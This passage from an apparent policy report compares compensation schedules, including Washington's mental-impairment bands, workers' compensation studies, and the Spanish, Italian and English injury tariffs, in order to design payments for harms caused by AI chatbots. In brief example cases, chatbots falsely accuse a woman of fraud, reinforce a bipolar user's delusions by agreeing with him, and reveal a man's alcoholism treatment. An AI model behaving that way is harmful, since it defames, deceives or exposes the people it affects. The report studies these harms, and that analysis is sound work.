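Washington has the most useful model for grading. Since 1974 its rules have divided permanent mental impairment into five severity bands. The descriptions below come from the Washington State Legislature's *Categories for evaluation of permanent impairments of mental health*, and the amounts, which apply to injuries from July 2026, come from Emery Reddy.

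| Band | Some of the signs | Share of whole body | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nervousness, irritability or worry that does not significantly alter the person's life | 0% | $0 |
| 2 | Mild depression or anxiety; productive activity possible most of the time | 10% | $27,097 |
| 3 | Periodic depression that disturbs sleep and eating; self-care not a problem | 25% | $67,742 |
| 4 | Very poor judgment, fear of being alone, some suicidal preoccupation | 45% | $121,935 |
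| 5 | Marked depression with weight loss, suicide attempts, or hallucinations for much of the time | 70% | $189,677 |

A worker in the top band receives more than one who loses an arm, whereas the nine-point insurance scale puts every purely emotional injury on its lowest step. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Impairments of mental health*, doctors grade how well a person functions once treatment has achieved all it can, compared with the person's condition before the injury. The man with bipolar disorder would therefore receive money only for any permanent worsening caused by the relapse. If he recovered fully after six months, he would receive nothing from this table, and Lind's week of fear would fall into band 1. Washington's scheme also generally rejects claims for illness caused by gradual stress at work, so the bands mostly measure the mental effects of injuries it has accepted.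 They show that a legislature can grade mental harm by its symptoms, but a schedule for AI harms would also need entries for temporary suffering.

### Deaths in factories and coal mines

Before workers' compensation, many injured workers collected nothing, so compulsory payments raised the cost of accidents to employers. In *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (1976), James Chelius tested whether employers responded. Using state records from the first four decades of the twentieth century, he compared deaths from machinery in states that had switched to workers' compensation with those in states that had not yet switched. Death rates fell after states switched.

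In coal mining, by contrast, fatal accident rates rose after states adopted workers' compensation laws. Price Fishback found this in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987), which covers the coal states from 1903 to 1930. The likely explanation is how miners worked. They were paid by the ton, so they earned nothing for time spent propping up the roof. Once compensation was certain, they had a little less reason to stop and set another prop. They were also hard to supervise, because they dug in separate underground rooms where a foreman might visit once a day, whereas a factory owner could put a guard on a machine and watch people use it. Mine owners would have had to hire many more foremen to make miners take more care, and may have found it cheaper to pay for the accidents.

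Both studies share a weakness because they relied on the same kind of comparison. States did not choose their adoption dates at random, and those that switched early may have been improving safety in other ways, so the size of either effect is less certain. The difference between industries is more persuasive because it fits what employers in each industry could control.

Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi studied the mature system in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989). They combined a new federal count of workplace deaths with survey data on individual workers and the benefits each could expect, which varied between states. They estimated that without workers' compensation the national rate of workplace deaths would be at least a fifth higher. This remains the strongest evidence that fixed payments save lives, but it is less certain than a before-and-after comparison within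 one state would be, because states with generous benefits may also differ from others in their unions, industries and inspections.

### Why reported injuries went up

Studies of non-fatal injuries often found that higher benefits went with more injuries. Alan Krueger's *Incentive Effects of Workers' Compensation Insurance* (1990) estimated that a 10% rise in benefits increased the share of workers receiving them by about 7%. If employers were becoming more careful, that share should have fallen.

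Workers' own decisions explain much of the difference. A worker with a sore back can choose whether to report it, and generous benefits make reporting more worthwhile. Deaths involve no such choice, so they are a better measure of safety. Generous benefits may also make some workers less careful, although few people would risk losing a hand to receive two-thirds of their pay.

Workers also decide when to go back to work. In *Workers' Compensation and Injury Duration* (1995), Bruce Meyer, Kip Viscusi and David Durbin tested whether higher payments affect that decision. Kentucky raised its maximum weekly payment from $131 to $217 in 1980. The change helped only workers who earned enough to reach the old maximum, so lower earners served as a comparison group. Higher earners' time off work lengthened by about a fifth, though their injuries were presumably no worse than before, while lower earners'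 time off hardly changed.

*Revisiting Incentive Effects in Workers' Compensation* (2012), by Erin Todd Bronchetti and Melissa McInerney, found that the number of claims responded much less to benefits than older studies had suggested. It used almost three decades of survey data and controlled more carefully for workers' past earnings, since high earners differ from low earners in more than their benefits. Some of the effect in the older studies therefore came from differences between workers rather than incentives.

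Most injured workers may never claim. In 1998, Jeff Biddle and his colleagues estimated that only 9% to 45% of people in Michigan whose doctors had reported a work-related illness filed for compensation, even though they had a doctor, an employer and a well-known scheme. If 9% of people in Lind's position collected $6,000, a developer's expected liability would be $540 per false accusation. At 45% it would be $2,700, which is still a third of the harm.

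### Premiums that follow a firm's own record

Most employers buy insurance, so an accident costs them money only if it raises their premium. Experience rating links the two. In a simplified version,

premium = Z × (the firm's own claims) + (1 − Z) × (expected claims for a firm of its size and industry).

Z, the weight given to a firm's own claims record, is a number between 0 and 1. It grows with the size of the firm because a small firm's record is mostly luck. If Z is 0.8 for a large manufacturer and 0.1 for a small workshop, an extra $10,000 claim raises the manufacturer's premium by $8,000 and the workshop's by $1,000. The workshop's competitors pay most of the cost of its accident. A firm that insures itself has a Z of 1.

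Workers in large and small firms can claim the same benefits, but large firms pay more of the cost. John Ruser used this difference to separate employers' reactions to benefits from workers' reactions. *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* (1985) covered 25 manufacturing industries in 41 states during the 1970s. Higher benefits were associated with more injuries, but the increase was smaller in industries with larger firms. Ruser found the same pattern in 1991 with records from individual factories.

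Large firms differ from small ones in other ways, and they have more to gain from discouraging claims. A manager can keep the premium down by fixing a machine, or by persuading an injured worker to take a few days of light duty and not file. Both produce the same improvement in the claims data. Christopher Bruce and Frank Atkins avoided part of this problem in 1993 by studying deaths in Ontario, where fatality rates in forestry and construction fell after the compensation board introduced experience rating in those industries during the 1980s. A 2007 review by Emile Tompa and his colleagues found moderate evidence that experience rating reduces injuries. Experience rating probably improves safety and also suppresses some claims, but nobody has measured well how much each contributes to the drop in claims.

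### What carries over to AI

AI developers are more like factory owners than mine owners, because a chatbot's answers usually come from computers that the developer runs, where it can add filters, test changes and record failures. If payments improve safety most where the firm controls the risk, they should work fairly well for false statements about named people.

Fixed schedules should work less well where users shape the outcome. Users can talk a chatbot out of its safeguards over weeks of conversation, and a developer may find it as costly to supervise them as mine owners found it to supervise miners. A $6,000 payment with no further conditions would also encourage people to produce harm in order to be paid for it. An injured worker has to convince a doctor, but anyone can keep asking a chatbot about himself until it accuses him of a crime.

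Experience rating suits the largest developers, which would handle enough claims for their own records to be reliable. A start-up that builds a companion app would, like the small workshop, pay mostly for other firms' mistakes. Claims suppression could be worse than in factories because a developer often holds the only record of the conversation. Alabama requires employers to report an injury within 15 days of learning of it, and developers could have a similar duty to report errors they discover. That duty would not help the man whose alcoholism treatment a chatbot revealed if the developer never noticed the conversation.

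The use of wages is the part of workers' compensation that carries over least to AI harms. New York's formula multiplies a weekly wage, but Lind's income has no connection with how ashamed she felt. Washington's flat amounts would be easier to adapt. Workers also put pressure on employers outside the compensation system, because they tend to demand more money for jobs they know are dangerous. Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor found in 1995 that wages of non-union coal miners and lumber workers fell after compensation laws took effect, which suggests that these workers paid for much of their new cover themselves. Chatbot subscribers might likewise pay for their cover through higher fees, but users of a free service pay no fee that could be adjusted.

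Users can leave a chatbot more easily than most workers can leave a job, so a developer whose product fails visibly will lose customers even without a schedule. But the man with bipolar disorder liked a chatbot that agreed with him, and his attachment to it was part of the harm. Lind and the man whose treatment was revealed could not leave a service they had never joined. In cases like theirs, more of the pressure on developers would have to come from the scheduled amount, regulators' fines and any remaining right to sue.

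Workers gave up the right to sue in exchange for medical care, wages during recovery and payments that usually arrive without a lawsuit. Lind needs no medical care and missed no work, so she would give up an $8,000 claim for a single payment of $6,000. That could still be a good trade if she would otherwise never find a lawyer. It would become a bad trade if the legislature abolished her right to sue and then left the $6,000 unchanged for forty years, as Alabama has done with its $220.

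## How European injury tariffs turn an injury into a sum

Spain, Italy, and England and Wales all use compensation schedules for people hurt in road accidents. Unlike American workers, who gave up the right to sue in exchange for scheduled payments, European road victims can still claim against the driver responsible, whose compulsory insurance pays. The schedule only sets the amount. These schedules also compensate for pain and lost enjoyment of life, which Alabama's workers' compensation does not pay for separately. A schedule for AI harms would have to cover these losses too, but nearly every entry in the European schedules is based on a physical injury.

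### Spain: points for the injury, money by age

Spain's parliament sets the amounts in tables attached to a traffic liability act. The current system dates from Law 35/2015, and the latest revision is *Ley 5/2025, de 24 de julio*, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2025). The amounts rise every year.

The scale has separate sets of tables for deaths, permanent after-effects and temporary injuries (Coca Verdaguer, *Modificacions en les indemnitzacions per mort i seqüeles*). Each set separates three kinds of loss. Basic personal harm covers the injury itself, at a standard sum. Particular personal harm covers what the injury did to this victim's life. Financial harm covers expenses and lost income, which victims have to document. Because lost income is counted separately, a high earner and a low earner with the same injury receive the same basic sum.

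Suppose a car hits a cyclist aged 40. She is left with a stiff shoulder, which a doctor scores at 10 points, and moderate post-traumatic stress disorder, which the doctor scores at 12. The law combines the two with a formula, where M is the higher score and m the lower:

total = M + (100 − M) × m ÷ 100

- Her total is 12 + 88 × 10 ÷ 100 = 20.8, which rounds up to 21 points.
- A table gives the money for each combination of points and age. If it gave €30,000 for 21 points at age 40 (a round, invented figure), that would be her basic sum.
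- Temporary suffering is paid by the day. In the 2015 text the rate was €52 for a day on which the injury kept her from much of her normal life and €30 for an ordinary day of recovery. Sixty of the former and forty of the latter add €4,320.

She would receive €34,320, plus her lost wages and treatment costs. A judge could add more if the shoulder injury ended an activity that mattered greatly to her. The 2015 range for the mildest grade of lost quality of life was €1,500 to €15,000. Judges can also add up to 25% of the basic sum, or €7,500 in her case, for exceptional harm that the tables do not cover.

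The 2025 revision raised the scores for post-traumatic stress disorder sharply.

| Severity | Points under the 2015 scale | Points under the 2025 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1–2 | 4–10 |
| Moderate | 3–5 | 11–15 |
| Severe | 6–15 | 16–25 |

Under the old scale the cyclist's disorder might have scored 4 points, for a total of 14. The revision raised her total to 21 without any change in her health. Because the money grows faster than the points, her basic sum would rise by more than half. Legislators can evidently score a mental illness on the same scale as a damaged joint, but within ten years they changed that score by a factor of about three.

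The daily payments cover temporary harm, unlike Washington State's severity bands, which compensate only permanent impairment. Under Spain's rates, the man whose chatbot reinforced his delusions would receive €9,360 for a six-month relapse at €52 a day, even if he recovered completely.

### Italy: a national table built from court awards

Italy has separate schedules for minor road injuries, with up to nine points of permanent impairment, and serious ones, with ten to a hundred. Parliament called for a single national table for serious injuries in 2005, but the government did not issue it until 2025. Meanwhile, judges in Milan had drawn up their own table, which Italy's highest civil court, the Corte di Cassazione, made the general benchmark for the whole country in 2011.

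The Italian government's *Relazione illustrativa* (2024), the report that accompanied the draft, explains how officials reached the new amounts. The business ministry, which proposed the table with the justice ministry, asked the insurance supervisor IVASS to do the calculations. IVASS started from the value of one point in the schedule for minor injuries. It then looked for a payment curve that rose faster than the degree of impairment and had the same total as Milan's 2018 table. That total, the sum of the payments to a one-year-old for every degree from 10 to 100, was about €35 million. In 2022 officials adjusted the multipliers to bring the curve closer to Milan's.

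The coefficients in Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Decreto del Presidente della Repubblica 13 gennaio 2025, n. 12* (2025) are enough to compute an award, for example for a 40-year-old whom a doctor rates at 20% permanent impairment.

- The base value of a point is €947.30. For a 20% impairment, the multiplier is 4.18254, which makes each point worth €3,962.12.
- Twenty points come to €79,242.
- The coefficient for age 40 is 0.806, which brings the sum down to €63,869.
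- For inner suffering, the table adds between 30.7% and 40.7%, depending on its intensity. The total is then between €83,477 and €89,864.

An 80-year-old with the same impairment would start from €48,496, because she will probably live with it for fewer years. A 40-year-old with twice the impairment would start from €197,917, about three times the €63,869. A judge may add up to 30% if the victim can document that the injury seriously affects particular parts of their personal life. On the €63,869 alone, that would add up to €19,161. The law treats the result as complete compensation for non-economic damage. The table excludes lost income because Italian law defines the damage it covers as harm to health, regardless of the effect on earnings.

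The table sets the value of a point but not how many points a victim receives. When the government wrote its report, the health ministry had yet to produce a companion list assigning points to each impairment, so medical experts continued to rate victims one by one. In a Milan case that reached the Corte di Cassazione, the injured man claimed an impairment of 35% and the insurer put it at 25%. Under the national table, that ten-point difference would be worth about €67,000 for a 40-year-old, before any addition for suffering.

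Inner suffering matters most for AI harms, but Italy's way of compensating it does not transfer well to them. Italian courts hold that no doctor can measure such suffering and that it differs from the injury's effects on daily life, yet the table sets compensation for it as a percentage of the bodily award. Maria Lind, whom a chatbot falsely accused of fraud, suffered fear and shame but no impairment, so her bodily award would be zero and she would receive nothing for her suffering.

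The Italian table already applies to some harm caused by AI, though. In April 2026 the Corte di Cassazione (2026) ruled that judges should use it as the preferred benchmark for serious harm to health, whatever the cause, and even for accidents before it took effect. They may depart from it only if they explain what is unusual about the case, but they can do so more easily outside road accidents and medical negligence. An Italian judge who found that a chatbot had left someone with a lasting psychiatric impairment of 10% or more would therefore start from the table's amounts.

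### England and Wales: a price for each month

The tariff in England and Wales covers only whiplash (neck and back strains typical of car crashes) with symptoms lasting up to two years. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for justice, sets the amounts in regulations that both houses of Parliament approve, and reviews them every three years. The first tariff applied to accidents from 31 May 2021. The amounts rose by about 15% for accidents from 31 May 2025 to reflect inflation, according to the official claims portal (Official Injury Claim, *Revised whiplash tariff now approved*, 2025). A minister told the Lords that the next review is due in 2027 (Parallel Parliament, *Whiplash Injury (Amendment) Regulations 2025 Debate*, 2025).

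A doctor estimates how long the symptoms will last, and the sum depends only on that duration, not on the victim's age, occupation or intensity of pain. Victims claim lost wages and the cost of treatment separately, and need evidence such as payslips and receipts.

Suppose a passenger has a sore neck for seven months and is nervous in cars. The Ministry of Justice's *The whiplash tariff and guidance on minor psychological injuries* (2025) lists £1,025 for whiplash lasting six to nine months with minor psychological injury. Without the nervousness, she would receive £965. *The Whiplash Injury Regulations 2021* (2021) let a court add up to 20% in exceptional circumstances, which would raise her award to at most £1,230.

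The ministry describes a minor psychological injury as one that happens on the same occasion as the whiplash, is less serious, and falls short of a diagnosable disorder. Its examples are travel anxiety and occasional lost sleep. The length of the anxiety doesn't affect the payment. A driver whose neck heals in three months but who fears the motorway for a year receives £300, just £25 more than someone with the same neck injury and no anxiety. Anxiety without a physical injury or a recognised psychiatric one brings no payment, so Lind would receive nothing here either.

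The English tariff sets one sum for each band of injury duration, so compensation jumps from one band to the next. It pays £275 for a neck injury that lasts three months and £565 for one that lasts a day longer. Spain's daily payments avoid such jumps but require counting the days. The English approach is cheaper to run because it needs only one medical report and a table lookup, and its simplicity would appeal to anyone designing a schedule for millions of small claims.

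### What the English tariff changed

The UK government introduced the tariff to cut the cost of whiplash claims and, with it, the price of car insurance. Italian officials set their amounts to match what courts already paid, while English ministers set theirs far below the usual awards for short injuries. The table compares the English tariff with average awards before the reform, using figures the government published in 2017.

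| Duration | Average award before the reform | 2021 tariff | 2025 tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | £1,750 | £240 | £275 |
| 6 to 9 months | £2,600 | £840 | £965 |
| 12 to 15 months | £3,500 | £2,040 | £2,335 |
| 18 to 24 months | £4,500 | £4,215 | £4,830 |

Compensation fell by 86% for a three-month injury and by 6% for a two-year injury. Pump Court Chambers (2025), a group of barristers, reports that claimants' lawyers still consider the amounts much too low after the 2025 increase. The comparison with earlier awards supports their view for short injuries. Ministers argued that the earlier awards were excessive and attracted exaggerated claims.

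Insurers have to register injury claims with a government office, the Compensation Recovery Unit, and registrations for motor accidents fell from roughly 650,000 a year before the pandemic to fewer than 400,000 a year afterwards. The tariff does not explain the whole drop. People drove less during the pandemic, and on the day the tariff began the government also raised the limit for small road injury claims to £5,000. Claimants below that limit cannot recover their lawyers' fees even if they win. A victim with a £240 claim and no way to pay a solicitor may well give up, so some of the missing claims were probably genuine. Nobody has measured how much of the drop came from less exaggeration and how much from people giving up on genuine claims.

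Settlements remained slow. In 2023 the House of Commons Justice Committee found that claims through the new portal took about 250 days to settle on average, and that some 350,000 were unresolved. The two sides seldom had to argue about the tariff amount, but they could still dispute who caused the crash, how long the symptoms would last, and what to pay for injuries that the tariff did not cover.

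Ministers had predicted savings of about £35 a year on a typical motor policy, and the law required insurers to supply data so that the Treasury could report on whether they had passed the savings on. Average premiums instead rose from a little over £400 in early 2022 to more than £600 two years later, according to the Association of British Insurers, mainly because repairs and replacement vehicles became more expensive. Premiums might have risen further without the tariff. Measuring the actual saving means comparing insurers' claims costs with an estimate of what they would have been without it, so the result depends on that estimate.

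The Ministry of Justice announced a fuller evaluation of the reforms for later in 2025, according to Kennedys' *Personal injury brief market insights July 2025* (2025). A useful evaluation would report how many genuinely injured people no longer claim. It would also examine road safety, since lower payments could in principle make drivers or their insurers care less about it. That effect is probably small, because drivers risk injury themselves and insurers pay the damages. A chatbot developer does not share the victim's injury, so the English experience is little evidence that cutting tariff amounts for AI harms would be safe.

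### People with one injury inside the tariff and one outside

Many crashes injure other parts of the body as well as the neck. In March 2024, the UK Supreme Court ruled on how to combine the awards for such mixed injuries in *Hassam v Rabot*, a case about two injured men, Rabot and Briggs.

Rabot had whiplash with minor psychological injury, for which the tariff gave £1,390, and knee injuries, for which a judge would ordinarily have awarded £2,500. The two awards added up to £3,890, but they partly compensated for the same pain and disruption, because Rabot had suffered from both injuries at once for several months. The trial judge therefore reduced the total to £3,100.

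Insurers wanted a much larger reduction. They argued that the tariff already compensated for all the pain suffered while the whiplash lasted, so a court should add something for the knee injuries only if they caused distinct suffering. Claimants' organisations wanted the two sums added in full. The Supreme Court approved the trial judge's method, in which a court adds the tariff amount to the ordinary award, then considers the total and removes any overlap. The total can never fall below what a court would have awarded for the injuries outside the tariff alone. The judges reasoned that Parliament had reduced damages for whiplash but not for other injuries.

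Under the English rule, an injury within the schedule does not bring the rest of the claim under it. In Alabama, by contrast, Roderick Harris was totally disabled but received only the scheduled sums for his fingers. The English rule is fairer to people with several injuries, but it makes an injury outside the tariff valuable. Rabot's knee injuries raised his award from £1,390 to £3,100.

Claimants and their lawyers had a reason to report other injuries alongside whiplash, and in the portal's early figures well over half of claims did so. Some of this shift is probably exaggeration and some is more complete reporting. Before the tariff, nobody gained much by listing a minor knee injury separately, so doctors and lawyers often folded it into the whiplash claim. Without comparable earlier records, the proportions are unknown. A similar shift had occurred in the years before the reform, when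 claims labelled "whiplash" fell while those labelled as neck or back injuries rose, and insurers concluded that lawyers had changed the label.

A schedule for AI harms would have similar boundaries. If it paid $500 for distress caused by a chatbot and left diagnosed depression to the courts, more claimants would seek a diagnosis. Some would be ill and would benefit from seeing a doctor, while lawyers would coach others on how to describe their symptoms. Drafters can reduce this incentive by avoiding large differences in payment between neighbouring categories. They can also add the adjoining harm to the schedule, which moves the boundary. England's tariff combined the lowest payments with the narrowest scope, so it gave claimants the strongest reason to claim for harms it didn't cover.

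### Equal sums for unequal people

The most common objection to tariffs is that they treat people as interchangeable. A stiff neck that is a nuisance to an office worker may keep a violinist from performing for a season, yet both receive £965 if it lasts seven months. The violinist can claim her lost fees separately, but not her despair at being unable to play, and the 20% uplift could add no more than £193.

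Four Italian courts turned this objection into a constitutional challenge to the schedule for minor road injuries. One of the cases concerned a passenger in Turin with a sprained neck. The Constitutional Court's *Sentenza 235/2014* records two complaints about equality. The first was that someone who hurt his neck in a fall would receive more than someone who hurt it in a crash, because courts used their own, more generous tables for other accidents. The second was that two people with identical injuries from a crash would receive nearly the same sum even if one suffered far more, because a judge could add no more than a fifth. The lower courts also argued that health is a fundamental right, which the state must protect through full compensation.

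The Constitutional Court rejected all of these objections. It answered that crash victims, unlike people injured in falls, have an insurer that the law obliges to pay. The extra fifth that judges may add leaves room for personal circumstances, including inner suffering. The court held that no constitution guarantees full compensation absolutely and that legislators may weigh it against other interests, in this case the interest of all insured drivers in affordable premiums. It stressed that the limits applied only to minor injuries and noted that the EU's Court of Justice had accepted the same schedule earlier that year.

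In *La Corte costituzionale e l'inedita funzione sociale del diritto alla salute*, Guffanti Pesenti (2014) objected that only other constitutional rights can limit the right to health, and that an economic interest in cheaper insurance is not one. She also found the ruling on equality hard to accept because the scheduled sums are so far below ordinary damages. This second point is strong, since certainty of payment is a reason to accept somewhat less, but not a discount of any size.

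The court's argument would also be much weaker for AI. It depends on compulsory insurance, which guarantees payment to victims and spreads the cost over drivers, who are both potential victims and potential wrongdoers. No such system exists for chatbots. A law that cut Lind's compensation would hold down the premiums of a developer whose product she never used. A legislature could rely on the Italian reasoning only if it first guaranteed that she would be paid.

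Defenders of tariffs also deny that judicial discretion delivers individual justice. A judge may assess one claimant with great care and still award twice as much as another judge would in a similar case, as happened in German courts in the Meta tracking cases. The Corte di Cassazione's 2026 ruling describes equity as having two aims, justice in the particular case and equal treatment of similar cases, and holds that unguided discretion often fails at the second. It repeats a warning from 2011 that competing methods of calculation leave the size of an award largely to chance, encourage claimants to shop for a favourable court and make settlements harder. Magnus (2025), in *Compensation for non-material damage in EU enactments*, adds a more basic reason for standard sums. Nobody can see or measure hurt feelings directly, and the law cannot simply adopt the victim's own valuation. Judges therefore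 have to rely on objective facts such as the gravity and duration of the harm, and on comparisons with other cases, as a tariff does in advance.

This answers the objection only in part. A table can capture an injury's duration and severity, but the violinist's loss also depends on who she is. The practical question is how much freedom judges should have to adjust the sums, and Italian history suggests they need some. In 2000 the government decreed fixed sums for minor injuries that judges could not adjust. The constitutional problem was so clear that parliament dropped that part of the decree, and the following year it passed a more flexible version.

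Milan's judges gave courts more room to adjust awards than any of the three legislatures did. Their table lets a court add up to 49% for an impairment of 10%, falling to 25% for impairments of 34% and above. This makes sense because total paralysis devastates nearly everybody, while the effect of a moderate injury depends more on how the victim lives. Most of the AI harms in this report would be at the mild end of a medical scale, where effects differ most from person to person. An accusation like Lind's would matter far more to an accountant than to a retired gardener. A uniform 20% band would probably be too narrow, but a wide band that judges could use freely would bring back the uncertainty the schedule was meant to remove.

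Courts seem more willing to accept standard sums for suffering than for provable financial losses. In 2000, Spain's Constitutional Court upheld most of an earlier traffic injury scale but struck down its limit on earnings lost during recovery when the driver was at fault. For AI harms, that is another reason to leave lost business, such as Wolf River Electric's, to ordinary proof.

The level of the payments also affects whether people regard a tariff as fair. Italy's Council of State, which reviews draft regulations, saw the 2025 national table as a way to keep compensation from falling below established levels, according to a paper from the Turin bar (Ordine degli Avvocati di Torino, 2025). It calculated that the new amounts were higher than those in the Milan court's table for impairments between 10% and 36% and above 82%, and lower in between. About 93% of seriously injured road victims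 fall into the groups that gain. However, the Milan trial court found that its own 2024 table would pay €21,529.50 more than the national one for a 35% impairment, probably because the Milan judges had since raised their amounts. Critics have questioned whether the new table's limits on payments for suffering and temporary injury are constitutional. The Corte di Cassazione left that question open because it was using the table only as a benchmark.

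Magnus argues that tables work best where similar cases are frequent enough to compare. Italian courts assess tens of thousands of serious injuries a year, and England registers hundreds of thousands of crash claims. Among AI harms, only loss of control over personal data has produced many similar claims, as in the German suits against Meta. False accusations by chatbots have produced a handful of rulings, so anyone drafting a table for them would have to rely on older disputes over reputation, for which Milan's judges have already written separate criteria.

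## Existing scales for damaged reputation, lost privacy and hurt feelings

Osservatorio sulla Giustizia Civile di Milano's *Tabelle milanesi* (2024) includes criteria for defamation alongside the city's table for bodily injury. Courts, regulators and settling parties have produced at least five other scales for harm without physical injury. Some grade the wrong, for example by how many people read a false story, while others grade the victim's reaction, for example by whether she needed a doctor. The choice matters for AI because the developer usually holds the records of what its system did, while evidence of how a victim felt has to come from the victim.

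### Scales that grade the wrong

A working group of the Milan observatory, which brings together judges and lawyers, read 89 defamation judgments from Milan, Rome and 12 other cities. It listed the factors the judges relied on and sorted the awards into five bands. The amounts below include a 17.5% increase for inflation up to January 2024.

| Band | Typical features | Amount | Share of the 89 judgments |
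|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Little-known speaker, mild insult, minimal circulation, a correction | €1,175–€11,750 | 27% |
| Modest | One statement with limited circulation | €11,750–€23,498 | 27% |
| Medium | Serious accusation, circulated nationally or widely in the victim's own community | €23,498–€35,247 | 22% |
| High | Famous speaker, national newspaper or broadcast, accusation of possible crime, strong intent | €35,247–€58,745 | 15% |
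| Exceptional | Left to the judge | Over €58,745 | 9% |

Other factors lower an award, such as an already damaged reputation or a photograph that hardly identifies the victim. The group also warns judges not to assume that a small audience means little harm, because a local paper with few readers can do great damage if the victim lives among them.

The Corte di Cassazione has ruled inconsistently on how binding the Milan criteria are. In March 2024 it held that judges must use them to assess press defamation and may adjust the result to the case, according to Foroeuropeo's *Diritto di cronaca* (2024). In September 2025 another section of the court held that the defamation table has no legal force because its makers have no power to legislate, and that judges may choose whether to use it, according to Foroeuropeo's *Corte di Cassazione, Sez. 3, Ordinanza n. 24349 del 02/09/2025* (2025).

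English judges based damages in the phone hacking cases mainly on how long the hacking lasted. Journalists at Mirror Group Newspapers (MGN) had listened to the voicemail of celebrities and their friends for years. In *Gulati v MGN* (2015), a High Court judge awarded eight victims between £72,500 and £260,250. He valued the hacking, the use of private investigators and each resulting article separately. He awarded about £10,000 for each year of frequent hacking, and less for years when it was less frequent. Alan Yentob, a BBC executive, received £85,000 although the papers had published nothing from his messages.

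MGN appealed, arguing that the sums were out of proportion to awards for bodily injury. The Court of Appeal upheld them and confirmed that victims could recover for losing control of private information as well as for distress. No statute requires the yearly rate, but later judges have worked from it, including the one who awarded Prince Harry £140,600 against MGN in 2023. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), however, the UK Supreme Court held that loss of control alone did not entitle a claimant to damages under the Data Protection Act 1998.

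At £10,000 a year, five years of Meta's tracking would lead to £50,000 in compensation, whereas German appeal courts have awarded between €500 and €3,000. Part of the gap arises because MGN's reporters chose their victims, listened to their messages and printed what they learned, while Meta's software collected data on almost everybody and used it mainly for advertising.

In Sweden, a person who seriously violates somebody through a crime against their person, liberty, peace or honour owes compensation for the violation itself, in addition to any payment for pain. Courts assess this compensation by prevailing social values, so the victim need not prove how she felt. The Tort Liability Act requires them to consider the nature and duration of the act and lists aggravating features, including humiliation, abuse of trust and acts likely to attract public attention. The Crime Victim Authority,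 which pays victims when the offender cannot, publishes standard sums for different crimes, and a reform in July 2022 roughly doubled the general level of compensation. Courts can depart from the standard sums.

A standard sum can leave out part of the wrong, as happened with a Swedish police register. In 2013 journalists revealed that police in southern Sweden had kept an unlawful list of thousands of people, most of them Roma and many of them children. The Chancellor of Justice, who settles claims against the state, set a payment of SEK 5,000 for each person listed. Eleven people on the list sued. A Stockholm court found that the police had registered them because of their ethnicity and awarded each a further SEK 30,000. An appeal court upheld the award in 2017.

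### Scales that grade the reaction

British employment tribunals award money for "injury to feelings" to workers whose employers discriminated against them. One tribunal gave Angela Vento, a probationary police officer, £74,000 for hurt feelings, psychiatric harm and aggravated damages. In 2002 the Court of Appeal cut the total to £32,000 and set three bands for later cases. The lowest is for isolated incidents, the middle one for serious cases, and the highest for the worst, such as long campaigns of harassment. For claims brought from April 2025 the Vento bands were:

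- Lower: £1,200 to £12,100
- Middle: £12,100 to £36,400
- Upper: £36,400 to £60,700, with more in exceptional cases

The presidents of the tribunals update the bands every year. The latest increase, for claims from 6 April 2026, follows retail prices, according to Employment Cases Update's *New Vento bands from 6 April 2026* (2026). Unlike Alabama's $220 a week, these amounts have kept up with prices since 2002, when the upper limit was £25,000. Tribunals are expected to work within the bands, but they choose the band and the amount within it. The bands are described by the employer's conduct, but the money compensates for its effect on the worker. The Employment Appeal Tribunal confirmed in 2019 that a single act can therefore reach the middle band if it hurt the victim badly enough.

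Australia's scale depends much more on the victim's reaction. In February 2014 the immigration department published a routine report containing a spreadsheet that named all 9,258 people in immigration detention, many of them asylum seekers, and gave their dates of birth, citizenship and details of their arrival by boat. The spreadsheet stayed on the department's site for about eight days and on the Internet Archive for about 16. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, ordered compensation in *WP and Secretary to the Department of Home Affairs* (2021). The table combines the OAIC's published categories with the earlier awards they were based on.

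| Category | Harm | Amount (AU$) | Earlier awards (AU$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No account or evidence of harm | 0 | None |
| 1 | General anxiety, worry or embarrassment | 500–4,000 | 2,000 and 3,500 |
| 2 | Moderate distress, perhaps with lost sleep or headaches | 4,001–8,000 | 7,500 |
| 3 | Significant or prolonged distress, perhaps treated by a family doctor | 8,001–12,000 | 8,500 |
| 4 | New or worsened mental illness, with referral to a specialist | 12,001–20,000 | 18,000 |
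| 5 | Extreme harm | Over 20,000 | None |

The categories are not based on how sensitive the data were or how many people saw them. Compensation under Australian law depends on how the claimant reacted, even if most people would have reacted differently, which is almost the opposite of the Swedish rule. In 2016, an English court awarded damages for a very similar mistake, after the Home Office had put a spreadsheet of asylum applicants online. Six people received between £2,500 and £12,500 each, roughly the range from category 2 to the bottom of category 5.

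Lawyers for the detainees asked for a base payment of AU$20,000 each for the loss of confidentiality they had all suffered. The commissioner refused because the statute compensates only people who show that they were individually harmed. The department had sent a notice to 9,086 of the detainees, but only 1,297 (14%) described any harm. Another 1,282 registered and sent nothing further. People who have fled a government may have good reasons not to write to another one, so the lack of submissions from the other 86% is weak evidence that they were unharmed.

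One detainee applied for a review, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal suspended the scheme in June 2021, according to OAIC's *Immigration Data Breach Privacy Complaint*. The tribunal decided the case in September 2023. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Loss or damage in data breaches* (2023) reports that the tribunal kept the ranges and rejected a lower base payment of AU$10,000, which would have cost AU$92.6 million for the whole group. The tribunal also declined to use sex discrimination awards as a yardstick. People who had missed the deadline could still claim if they had a reasonable explanation. Within each category, the assessor had to compare claimants and place them on a spectrum, as Mallesons' *Representative complaints under the Australian Privacy Act* explains.

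The tribunal also took the assessments away from the department. The government appointed a law firm to run the scheme, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *Compensation Assessment Scheme Notice* (2024) announced it to the people affected ten years after the leak. The firm recommends an amount for each applicant, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Data breach* (2024). The total paid does not appear to be public. The scale was supposed to resolve claims quickly, but it took longer than many lawsuits, mainly because the parties fought over who qualified.

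The commissioner wrote that the categories were specific to this leak and were not a formula for other privacy cases. The law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley (2022) nevertheless read them as a "tariff" for breaches of the Privacy Act. The state of Victoria's privacy regulator, OVIC, offers its own severity table as a general guide. It expects medical evidence mainly from people who claim large sums, according to its *Assessing compensation claims for loss in privacy complaints*.

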